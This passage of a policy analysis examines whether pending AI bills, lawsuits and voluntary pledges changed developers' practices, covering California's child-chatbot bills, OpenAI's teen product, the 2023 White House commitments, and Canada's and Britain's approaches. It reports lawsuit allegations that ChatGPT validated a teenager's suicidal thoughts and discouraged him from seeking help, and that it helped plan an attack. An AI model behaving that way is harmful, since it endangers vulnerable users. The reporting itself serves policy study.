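|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law nearly certain, whatever companies do | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | None |
| Open contest | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | More than 4 |
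| Long shot | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8 | More than 8.5 |

A pledge offered in place of a law is worth most when the company can change whether the law passes. It is worth nothing when the law will pass anyway, which is when early compliance is worth most. In the open contest, a successful pledge cuts the chance that the law passes from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the private benefit needed to justify early compliance from 4 to 7. A company that believes its pledge has worked should therefore put less effort into preparing for the law.

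When several legislatures consider similar bills, a company has more reason to comply early and less reason to offer a pledge to any one state. Suppose three states each have an independent 0.2 chance of passing essentially the same law, and any one of the laws would impose the full cost. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. A pledge that fully satisfied one state would lower this only to 0.36, so it would be worth about 13, compared with 20 if that state were the only one. Early compliance would need a private benefit of only about 2.7, compared with 7 if a single state were considering a bill. Real legislatures are not independent, since they copy from each other and face the same lobbyists, but the direction of the effect should hold. Federal preemption would reverse the effect by making the risk depend mostly on one legislature again.

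These conditions are simplified. Companies do not know p and may estimate it poorly. A law also affects competitors, so a developer that already has expensive safeguards may gain if rivals are forced to pay for them too. For that developer, L is small or even negative, and a pledge meant to stop the law would make no sense, although the developer might comply early at little cost. Protections for minors on chatbots are a promising place to look for early compliance, because companies faced lawsuits and bad publicity as well as bills, so b was probably large. Pledges that companies signed at a government's invitation are the natural test of the other condition.

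### What should happen after a veto

A veto makes a law less likely but rarely rules one out. Whether a company then keeps a practice depends on when the costs of that practice arise.

Suppose a developer has built an incident-monitoring system that saves more each year than it costs to run. The developer will keep it after a veto, because the money spent building it is already gone and the system more than covers its upkeep. Suppose the same developer also pays for a yearly outside audit that costs more than it brings in through customer confidence. It accepted that loss while a bill was pending, but after the veto it has no reason to, unless it expects another bill soon. So one-off investments should mostly survive a veto, and practices with recurring costs should fade. Among AI safety practices, repeated testing of each new model, outside audits and holding back a release are most at risk.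 Reporting channels, published documents and changes to employment contracts should last, even if nobody at the company cares about them.

Safety practices can fade without outsiders noticing. A company that stops publishing its test results will attract criticism, but one that cuts its testers' time with a model from six weeks to two may not. The company would then still have the practice in name but no longer fund it.

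*The Political Carbon Cycle* (Aggarwal, 2024) provides some evidence of fading from outside AI. It compares corporate emissions after close elections for state governor. Which party wins such an election is nearly a matter of chance, so states that narrowly elected a Republican should otherwise resemble those that narrowly elected a Democrat. Emissions rose after a Republican replaced a Democrat. The paper concludes that managers use their discretion to suit powerful politicians, and that companies' voluntary pledges to reduce pollution have limited effect. The model predicts this rise because cutting emissions is a recurring cost. But a new governor also changes how strictly a state enforces its existing laws, which a veto doesn't do, so a veto's effect on AI developers could be smaller.

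### Free-riding, and why a small industry has less of it

A law applies to a whole industry, so a company that helps prevent one also helps its competitors. Each company would therefore like the others to bear the cost. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation can make a voluntary agreement less likely when more than one firm is involved.

Suppose a law would cost each of five developers 100, and pledges from all five would cut the probability that it passes by 0.2. If each pledge contributes equally, one developer's pledge lowers the probability by 0.04, which is worth only 4 to that developer. Each developer then has reason not to sign a pledge that costs 10, although all five pledges together would be worth 20 to each of them. If the same total reduction were spread across fifty developers, a single pledge would be worth 0.4 to the developer who signed it.

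The result changes if legislators will be satisfied only when every developer has signed. Each signature then decides the outcome, so it is worth the full 20 to the developer and paying 10 makes sense. Getting everyone to sign is easier with five companies than with fifty, because the chief executives can meet in one room and everyone can see who hasn't signed.

Some companies may act even if others don't. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses an industry-wide target. In the model, a stable group of firms can form to meet the target, with no member gaining by leaving and no outsider gaining by joining. The other firms benefit without contributing, and the industry as a whole still prefers this to the tax. But the arrangement does not minimise costs, because participating firms have to make increasingly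 expensive cuts while cheaper ones go unmade elsewhere.

Frontier AI is close to the favourable case, because the largest developers have the most to lose from a law aimed at the largest models and may be willing to act even if others do not. When legislators want every major company to sign a pledge, however, the least willing one gains bargaining power. It can refuse until the terms suit it, which would tend to produce pledges that ask for little. A pledge also does not bind developers who did not sign it, and an accident at one of them could lead to the law that the signatories were trying to avoid.

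Companies may fail to agree on self-regulation even under a strong threat of legislation. Meyer studied intermodal transport, which moves freight containers between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission threatened to legislate if the industry did not regulate itself. The industry took the threat seriously, and public authorities had a fairly high degree of control over the private process. Self-regulation failed anyway, an outcome Meyer called "rather puzzling". The theory that such threats lead to self-regulation would have predicted an agreement in this case, which is a reason for caution when using it to explain why AI companies made a pledge.

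### What threatened rules did in other industries

The evidence that the threat of a law changes what companies do is strongest for disclosure. *Responding to Public and Private Politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2008) found that large American firms were more likely to disclose their climate strategies when states threatened to regulate their industry. Shareholder resolutions had a similar effect, whether activists had filed them against the firm itself or against others in its industry.

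Reid and Toffel also found that threats to regulate other industries made a firm more likely to disclose. If AI companies respond the same way, a bill could affect developers it would not have covered. A bill on companion chatbots might, for instance, encourage a company that sells only to businesses to publish more about its models. Comparing covered and uncovered developers would then understate the bill's influence.

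But local politics may explain some of what looks like a response to threatened climate rules. Hoover and Fafatas, in *Political environment and voluntary disclosure in the U.S.*, studied S&P 500 companies that had received a questionnaire from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that collects climate data. Companies with headquarters in more Democratic states were more likely to disclose. Such states are also more likely to propose climate rules, so it is hard to tell whether companies there are responding to the threat of regulation, to local politics, or to the views of managers and staff who live there. The same problem is acute for AI, because several leading developers have their headquarters in California, where the most prominent state bill originated.

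Hsueh, a policy researcher at Arizona State University, made a better comparison, between American and foreign companies among the world's 500 largest. During the period she studied, 2011 to 2015, President Barack Obama announced a series of executive actions on climate change, which made regulation more likely in the United States but not elsewhere. Companies based in the United States were more likely than the others to take part in carbon disclosure, and they disclosed more. Local politics is a less convincing explanation here, although American firms may have differed from foreign ones in other ways. Obama could act by executive order without Congress, so his announcement was probably a more credible threat than most AI bills have been.

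Disclosure is an easy response, and a company that answers a questionnaire about its emissions has not necessarily cut them. These studies support the idea that a bill can lead AI companies to publish more, but they provide little evidence about whether it would lead them to test more thoroughly or delay a release.

The closest study of changes inside companies is *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (2015), which followed American oil and gas firms from 1982 to 2010. It compared the effects of climate activists' testimony at congressional hearings with those of their protests against particular firms. Firms tended to adopt new internal practices after testimony and to change how they presented themselves to the public after protests. Firms under heavy pressure from protesters also responded less to pressure through Congress, and vice versa. If this holds for AI, some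 of a bill's effects will be on internal procedures that outsiders seldom see, and a hearing on a bill might achieve less at a company already facing a public campaign.

Companies may not keep the promises they make under the threat of a law. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry faced the prospect of much stricter rules. Its trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical firms. Members did not improve faster than the rest, and may have improved more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties for members who fell short, and King and Lenox took the result as a sign that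 self-regulation is difficult without such penalties.

Responsible Care is probably the closest precedent for AI developers' pledges, which also lack penalties. A small chemical company could hide among its many peers, which is much harder for a frontier developer. But chemical companies had to report their toxic releases to the government in a standard form, and researchers could use the reports to compare members with non-members. Nothing comparable exists for the risk from an AI model, so a failure like Responsible Care's could go undetected for longer.

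Research on self-policing suggests that companies do it more reliably when regulators inspect them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examines a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that offered lower penalties to companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) follows industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their commitments to police themselves. Facilities under heavy surveillance by regulators were more likely to do so, as were those that made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

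Segerson and Miceli's model implies that a stronger threat produces a better agreement, but it assumes that the company will do what it agreed to. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats suggests that a company under direct threat may sign readily and then put in little effort. The facilities they studied were already subject to a law and to inspectors, while frontier developers in the United States have had no comparable inspectors for most of the time since 2023. The results are therefore better evidence of what an enacted AI law could do for existing frameworks than of what a pending bill could do. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a company will carry out a pledge made under pressure as well as one its staff wanted.

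A substitute pledge also has to reduce the odds of a law, or the company has wasted its money. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*). They described companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much regulation people then wanted. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which a small industry can arrange most easily. This may help explain why an AI company that hopes to hold off a bill would want its competitors to sign too. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted, so they do not show how far a bill's odds fall when its supporters become somewhat less keen.

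Pledges can also backfire. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcing changes to corporate practices can increase support for legislation, depending on the listener's political orientation. One explanation is that the announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought about. In the notation above, p₁ would then be higher than p₀, and no pledge would be worth making to avoid a law. AI developers seem especially exposed to this. A company that promises to test its models for help with biological weapons tells the public that such help is a real possibility, and gives legislators a requirement the company has already said it can meet.

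## Doing early what a bill would require: chatbots and minors

Companies' changes have followed AI bills most closely where children use chatbots. Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, all restricted what teenagers could do with their products, while legislators in California and Washington were writing bills that would have required similar restrictions. Parents were also suing some of the companies over their children's deaths, so it is unclear from the timing alone how much the bills contributed.

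### What early compliance would look like

A company that complies early because it expects a bill to pass would work from the bill's text and start with whatever takes longest to build, such as a way to estimate users' ages. It would have little reason to announce anything until the product was ready. A company offering a voluntary pledge as a substitute for legislation wants legislators to notice, so it would announce the pledge before they vote, even if it had built nothing. A company responding to a lawsuit would start with the fault the complaint describes, whether or not any bill mentioned it.

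The same parental controls may help a company in court, help persuade a governor that a ban is unnecessary, and meet a requirement that takes effect two years later. Lawsuits also give a company more to gain by acting now. If that gain covers nearly the whole cost of the change, even a bill that is unlikely to pass could lead the company to act, but the bill would deserve only a small share of the credit.

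### The bills and the companies' changes

California's AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an official analysis, lists six kinds:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
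- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interactions
- validating the child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

The bill covered general-purpose products such as ChatGPT if they simulated a lasting humanlike relationship. According to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), amendments of 5 September 2025 narrowed the bill by removing whistleblower protections and a restriction on using children's information for training.

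SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, had fewer requirements than AB 1064. Companies would have to publish a protocol for handling suicidal content, tell minors that they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Tech Policy Press called the bills "dueling proposals". The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced on 13 October that he had signed SB 243. He vetoed AB 1064 the same day, writing that its restrictions were broad enough to "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

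The federal GUARD Act would have deliberately imposed such a ban, at least for AI companions. The bill was introduced on 28 October 2025, according to releases from Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025) and the office of his cosponsor, Senator Mark Warner (*Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). It would also have made chatbots disclose that they are not human, and created new crimes for companies whose AI solicits or produces sexual content with minors.

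Character.AI made its announcement one day later, on 29 October. It would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November and limit their time until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

OpenAI had moved earlier, announcing on 2 September 2025 that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. It also planned to predict users' ages and treat anyone whose age it couldn't determine as a minor, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is rolling out age-appropriate features for teens*.

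| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lawsuit | A judge let a family's wrongful-death case against Character.AI proceed |
| 26 August 2025 | Press | The New York Times reported on Adam Raine's death and his use of ChatGPT |
| 2 September 2025 | Company | OpenAI announced parental controls |
| September 2025 | Bills | California's legislature passed AB 1064 and SB 243 |
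| 13 October 2025 | Bills | Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 |
| 17 October 2025 | Company | Meta announced parental controls for its chatbots |
| 28 October 2025 | Bill | Senators introduced the GUARD Act |
| 29 October 2025 | Company | Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 9 December 2025 | Regulators | 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies |
| 9 January 2026 | Ballot proposal | OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a joint measure |
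| 18 August 2026 | Company | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens |
| 31 August 2026 | Bill | California's legislature passed SB 1119 |
| 10 September 2026 | Laws | Newsom signed SB 1119 and twelve other children's technology bills |
| October 2026 | Lawsuit | Eight states sued OpenAI |
| 28 October 2026 | Law | New York banned "unsafe" companion features for minors |

### Lawsuits and other pressure

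In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) listed protections that six companies had introduced and attributed them to "lawsuits and growing concerns over harms to children". This is the best evidence of the companies' motives because Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee, and her staff could easily have credited her own vetoed bill. They connected Character.AI's ban to lawsuits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, and OpenAI's parental controls to a lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

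The timing of OpenAI's parental controls supports the committee's view. AB 1064 had been pending since February 2025 and had passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 12 in early June, but OpenAI announced the controls in September, a week after the coverage of Raine's death. The content of the controls also supports that view. Raine's family alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family for help. An alert to parents directly addresses that complaint, and neither AB 1064 nor SB 243 required one. OpenAI may already have been developing parental controls, and it may have hoped that they would impress Newsom, but there is little sign that it based them on either bill.

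Character.AI had faced the threat of damages for longer. In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer case rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and let the family proceed with a product liability claim. More families sued that September, and the Setzer case later settled. Excluding minors from open-ended chat limits the number of future plaintiffs more reliably than any content filtering can.

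Regulators were involved too. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assessed the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Such an inquiry imposes no penalty, but the companies must answer. Character.AI's announcement of its decision cited news reports and questions from regulators, and Computer Weekly noted that the decision followed an investigation into the company's chatbots. The attorneys general sent their letter too late to have caused any of that autumn's changes, though it may have encouraged later ones.

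Insurers and app stores are weaker candidates. Insurers have an interest in wrongful-death claims, but neither the committee's list nor OpenAI's public explanations mention them. App stores will matter more from 2027, when another California law, AB 1043, requires them and operating systems to send developers each user's age bracket. A company that builds its own age prediction before then may be preparing for AB 1043, which has already passed.

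The lawsuits and the bills are also hard to separate, because the same families pushed for both. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, as K-12 Dive reported, and bereaved parents joined Hawley when he presented the GUARD Act. Without the deaths, there would probably have been fewer bills, less press coverage and no wrongful-death suits. But the legislators gave the families a national audience, which may have increased the pressure on companies regardless of what a bill said or how likely it was to pass.

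### The day between the GUARD Act and Character.AI's ban

Campaigners saw the ban as a response to the bill. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* credited the act with "lighting a fire under Big Tech" and gave Character.AI as its example. The bill would have banned AI companions for minors, and Character.AI did much the same by stopping minors from using its characters as companions.

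The bill's introduction on 28 October probably did not cause Character.AI's decision to cut off minors, which the company announced a day later. By then it had settled on a cut-off date, temporary time limits, a way to check ages, and a replacement product in which minors could still create content with characters. It almost certainly began that work before 28 October. The introduction could have affected the day of the announcement. The company could also have expected the bill, because senators' staff often circulate drafts before introducing a bill and the September hearing was public.

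Comparing companies doesn't show whether the bill or the lawsuits led to Character.AI's ban. When the company announced it, ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok all still accepted users as young as 13, according to Computer Weekly. Those products faced the same federal bill, so the bill alone wasn't enough to make a company exclude teenagers. But it would have hurt Character.AI most, because companionship was its main business, while a general-purpose chatbot can drop its companion features and keep its teenage users. Character.AI also faced some of the most serious lawsuits, so either the bill or the lawsuits could explain why it went further than its competitors.

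Lawsuits don't explain all of these measures either. The committee's list also includes Google, Snap and xAI, which adopted measures such as content filters for teenagers and tools for parents, but the committee names no case against any of them. Some may have acted to avoid similar lawsuits, or because their competitors had raised the standard. The threat of a law probably also contributed, but the companies' measures were so different that they can't all have been following one bill.

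### What the veto of AB 1064 changed

Companies went further after the veto. Four days later, Meta announced controls that included summaries of teenagers' chats for parents, restrictions on sensitive topics and daily time limits. SB 243, which Newsom signed, required none of these. Character.AI announced its ban for minors twelve days after Meta's announcement. Opponents of AB 1064, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had argued that a general-purpose model might be able to comply only by banning everyone under 18. Character.AI's ban came close to that outcome, even though AB 1064 never became law.

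OpenAI kept its protections for teenagers but relaxed its rules for adults. Two days after the veto, CNBC reported that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to use age prediction to distinguish adults from minors, even if no legislature requires it.

The threat of legislation continued after the veto, so all this is not good evidence that companies never needed the bill. SB 243 was already law, and the GUARD Act was introduced fifteen days later. Newsom had also promised to develop another bill in 2026, although *California's next AI chatbots fight* (Axios, 2025) reported that it was unclear what would satisfy him. A company that expected stricter rules before the veto had little reason to stop expecting them afterwards. The veto probably delayed California's law by about a year and changed its terms.

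AB 1064's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, could still pursue a ballot measure, which California voters can pass without the governor's approval. The group and OpenAI each prepared one, then merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) announced on 9 January. It would have required age checks, given parents control over their children's use, and banned advertising aimed at children. It would also have barred chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar Common Sense bill the previous year, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* pointed out.

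OpenAI was complying early, but it was also trying to decide what the law would say. Child safety groups noticed, and an open letter in March urged Californians to oppose OpenAI "writing its own regulations". One group, Children Now, complained of loopholes and weak enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the measure, and legislators built SB 1119 partly on the measure's framework.

The failure of AB 1064 may therefore have affected OpenAI's political position more than its product. OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a children's chatbot bill, but within three months of the veto the company was publicly backing age checks, audits and limits on emotional manipulation. Common Sense Media could threaten a ballot campaign partly because it had already shown that such a bill could pass both houses.

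### ChatGPT for Teens and SB 1119

The strongest candidate for early compliance is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, thirteen days before the legislature passed SB 1119 and more than ten months before most of the bill's duties take effect. Before the launch, the Senate had passed the bill 39–0, and Newsom had been promising a law for most of a year. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills. OpenAI could reasonably have treated some law of this kind as close to certain, which is when early compliance makes most sense.

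The table compares ChatGPT for Teens with the law already in force and with the final text of SB 1119, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces. The product details come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), except for the timing of break reminders, which comes from NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

| Subject | SB 243 (in force) | SB 1119 (as signed) | ChatGPT for Teens |
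|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | Break reminder at least every three hours | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day | Break reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours |
| Memory of past chats | No rule | Off by default, with an exception from age 16 if guardrails are effective | Part of the service |
| Romance | Measures against sexually explicit content | Measures against expressing romantic interest | Rule against romantic language |
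| Claims about itself | Must disclose that it is an AI | Measures against claiming to be human or conscious | Rule against implying feelings or consciousness |
| Risk of self-harm | Referral to crisis services | Alert to a linked parent, or direct access to a crisis line | Alerts to linked parents in limited high-risk situations |
| Independent audit | No rule | Required | Not part of the launch |

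ChatGPT for Teens went beyond SB 243 in several places, so that earlier law doesn't fully explain it. Most of the additions moved toward what SB 1119 would require. But OpenAI offered a reminder after 90 minutes instead of adopting the one-hour limit, the bill's most distinctive requirement, which had been in the text since June at the latest. It also kept memory, which the June version of the bill would have switched off unless a parent agreed. A company designing its product to comply with the bill would probably have started with the time limit and memory, because they affect how the product works and how long people use it.

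OpenAI's stated reasons do not include a legal requirement. Its launch announcement cited developmental science, expert advice and a commitment to "put teen safety first". Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), the company's policy chief, wrote in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that SB 1119 "builds on youth safety measures that OpenAI has supported through our products", presenting the product as a model for the bill. This account suits OpenAI, but the dates partly support it. The bill's June text had no clause on romance, but the ballot measure OpenAI had backed in January did.

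Some of the resemblance between SB 1119 and ChatGPT for Teens comes from changes to the bill, including changes to its rules on memory. By the time Newsom signed it, the bill let companies leave memory on by default for users aged 16 and over if their safeguards were effective. In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) thanked policymakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and described memory as integral to the teen product. Legislators made late amendments the same day, including one that narrowed families' right to sue, according to Gizmodo.

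The evidence for early compliance is moderate here and weak for the changes of autumn 2025. OpenAI probably expected a law and chose protections that would help it comply, starting with those it already wanted and leaving the costly ones for later. Given the lawsuits, it might well have launched a teen product even without SB 1119, but perhaps later or with fewer controls. Anything it adds after 10 September 2026 to meet the July 2027 deadline is an effect of the enacted law.

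### Where the vetoed text went

SB 1119 keeps most of AB 1064's list of chatbot behaviors to prevent. The new law covers self-harm, disordered eating, sexual content, unlicensed treatment and discouraging a child from seeking help. It replaces the clause on validating a child's beliefs with one on excessive flattery, which avoids an objection that AB 1064 would have made companies and regulators judge what is factually true. SB 1119 also sets a weaker legal test. AB 1064 would have barred a chatbot that could foreseeably behave in the listed ways, whereas SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent such behavior, along with risk assessments and audits. A company that keeps children off its chatbot avoids most of these duties.

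SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine, was one of thirteen bills that Newsom signed on 10 September. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, considered another of the bills potentially the most controversial. That bill requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms.

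New York stayed closer to the vetoed bill. The California committee described New York's S9051 as building on AB 1064's language, and some Californian child advocates wanted SB 1119 to copy parts of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 28 October 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the ban defines a dozen unsafe features and that violations could lead to damages or even the shutdown of the chatbot. AB 1064 had itself taken its definition of a companion chatbot from an earlier New York law. The vetoed bill had a clearer effect on later legislation than on what any company did while it was pending.

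### Practices without injured plaintiffs

Chatbot protections are a poor guide to how developers will treat catastrophic risks. A family can sue over a death, and a jury can understand the conversation that preceded it. If a developer skips a test for whether its model helps with biological weapons, nobody can bring a comparable case until a model has helped someone cause harm, which is too late for a lawsuit to prompt the test. Without the threat of lawsuits, developers gain less from acting early, so a bill would need a much better chance of passing to have the same effect.

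Lawsuits over violence are the nearest equivalent. After an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, court filings alleged that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not told the police. Cases like this could push developers to monitor users more closely and report threats sooner. They give developers less reason to test an unreleased model for abilities that nobody has yet misused, or to secure its weights against theft.

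A bill's influence is easier to detect when there are no plaintiffs. If a developer started commissioning independent audits of its catastrophic-risk tests soon after a bill proposed them, a wrongful-death suit would be an unlikely explanation. The other possible explanations, besides the bill, would be things like customer demands, staff concerns and pledges to governments.

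## Voluntary pledges made in place of a law or until one came

Many of frontier developers' promises about catastrophic risks were made to governments, in documents that carry no penalties. Some of these are substitute pledges, meant to head off a law. Others are interim codes, which a government issues for use until its bill passes. The two kinds can contain identical promises, but they are different evidence of a bill's influence.

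A voluntary code meant to apply until a bill passes exists because of that bill, so if a company changes its conduct to follow the code, the bill is partly responsible even if it never passes. When a company makes a pledge in place of a law, the threat of a law is responsible only if the company signed because it feared one. The company may instead have signed for publicity or to please a president.

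Interim codes and substitute pledges should also develop differently over time. When the bill behind an interim code fails, no law is coming to replace the code, and officials have less reason to follow up with the signatories. A substitute pledge has served its purpose once the threat of a law has passed, and a company will then keep following it only if it has other reasons to.

### The White House commitments of 2023

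On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- make it easier for outsiders to report flaws
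- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models could and could not do
- give priority to research on harms to society
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document was therefore partly an interim code, although it was not tied to any particular bill.

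Congress was discussing tougher ideas that summer but had put very little in writing. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. On 8 September, seven weeks after the first companies signed, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published an outline that included licensing, an independent oversight body and legal liability. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was planning to hold private forums with executives and experts before anyone drafted a comprehensive law. Hawley and Blumenthal had one AI bill pending in July, on lawsuits over generative AI, but the commitments do not deal with liability.

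Binding rules were likely to come sooner from the White House than from Congress. When the White House announced the commitments, it said it was also preparing an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. Biden signed the order on 30 October, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. A company that signed the commitments in July to avoid binding rules therefore avoided them for only three months.

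Altman's testimony also makes it harder to argue that companies made the commitments to escape licensing, since OpenAI, the best-known signatory, was publicly asking for it. A company can favour licensing in general and still oppose a particular bill, as OpenAI's later opposition to SB 1047 suggests. But the unpassed proposals of 2023 look more like part of a general expectation of regulation than a threat that led companies to make these eight promises. Some of the promised work had also begun before the companies signed. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4 and published a system card for it in March.

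The most thorough check on whether companies kept their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and co-authors. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little above 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

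A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, so a developer that protects its weights well but doesn't say how could still get a zero. The pledge gave outsiders no way to tell such a company from one with poor security, and Wang and her co-authors recommended that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet their commitments. The scores also don't measure the pledge's effect, because OpenAI earned credit for practices it had before July 2023 as well as for any it added afterwards.

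The 2023 commitments outlasted the Biden order that followed them, though not very securely. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A few weeks later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. By then no official was checking. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would clarify how they connect to its current practices.

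### Canada's code and the bill it was waiting for

Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI is the clearest interim code among these cases. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. The bill focused on "high-impact" systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations. Officials expected the Act to take effect in 2025 at the earliest. In September 2023, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, issued the code to apply until the Act took effect.

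The code grouped its measures under accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Developers of widely available systems were to describe the kinds of data they had trained on, work on a free way to detect AI-generated content, and use several lines of defence, including third-party audits before release. In places the code went further than the White House commitments.

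Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, signed the code at the start, as did BlackBerry, OpenText and Telus. By March 2025, more than forty organisations had signed. Many of them used or researched AI but did not train large models. The largest American developers had not signed. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, one of Canada's biggest technology companies, publicly rejected the code, arguing that the country needed builders more than referees.

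Nobody was assigned to monitor the signatories. The code required no reports and named no body to receive complaints. As a result, there is little evidence of whether the code led any signatory to commission an audit or test a model more carefully.

Of the Canadian code's signatories, Cohere came closest to being a frontier developer. It had signed the White House commitments on 12 September 2023, fifteen days before Champagne launched the code, so it had already made many of the same promises. Its safety framework came out only at the Seoul deadline and scored lower than any other developer's. None of this suggests that the Canadian bill, through the code, changed much at Cohere.

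The code may have influenced the bill more than it influenced companies. In November 2023, two months after the launch, Champagne proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose AI systems, which the original text had hardly considered. The bill lapsed in January 2025 before Parliament passed them, and the code stayed in place with no bill pending to replace it. In March the government announced more signatories and published a guide for organisations that use AI systems. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said that he would not simply bring the old bill back and that Canada should put less emphasis on regulation.

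The bill led to the code, whereas the 2023 proposals in Congress cannot be said to have led to the White House commitments. But the government chose the companies it could reach over those whose models posed the largest risks, and it had no way to find out what any of the companies did.

### Testing access in Britain

In Britain, the main practice is to give government testers access to models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their most advanced models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

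The then Conservative government had said it would not rush to regulate, so the developers' agreement cannot have been a response to a British bill. The developers were slow to act on it, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had yet to give the institute access to their models before release.

Labour then made the threat of legislation explicit. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme. In November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

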